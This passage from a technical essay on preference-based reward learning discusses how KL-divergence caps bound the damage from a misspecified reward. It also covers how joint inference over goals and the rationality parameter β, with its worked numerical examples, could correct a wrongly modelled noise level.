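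Keeping the policy close to behaviour that people already accept limits the damage however wrong the learned reward is, so this protection does not depend on a choice model. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 times in some situation. If its KL divergence from the current behaviour there is capped at 0.1, even a completely wrong reward can raise the mistake rate to at most 3.7%. In a situation where the assistant does something useful half the time, the same cap allows that rate to rise to 72%.

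A 37-fold increase in the probability of a serious mistake may still be unacceptable. A rule that no action may become more than 1.44 times as likely would also allow the increase from 50% to 72%, but it would keep the probability of the mistake below 0.15%. How well either limit works depends on how good the starting behaviour is, and either may rule out large improvements. In Gölz and colleagues' example, the KL limit kept the chatbot from learning the answer that almost everybody preferred.

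### When β depends on the preference

Lu and colleagues' joint updating keeps a separate probability for every combination of goal and β, so it can represent a β that depends on what the person wants. This would help in the earlier example, where a wrong β curve made the system increasingly certain that the user preferred 120° when the true preference was 80°. If the system includes both β = 1 and β = 4 for each preference, the true combination is among its candidates, and each choice multiplies the odds of 80° over 120° by about 1.11 on average.

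Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would typically take about 44 choices. The users in Carroll and colleagues' simulation made only ten choices each, which would give odds of about 2.8 to 1, and their preferences changed along the way. Joint updating also requires the reward to have a fixed size, as it does on the circle.

Shah and colleagues' planner takes the reward function as an input, so it could learn in advance the whole curve of how noise varies with what a person wants. To do this, it would need data from enough people whose preferences the designer already knows, spread over the whole preference space. Using response times would make such people unnecessary if the drift-diffusion model is right and only the threshold varies. But Krause and Oosterhuis, Shah and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all ran their simulations with noise that did not depend on what the person wanted, so they did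 not test either approach.
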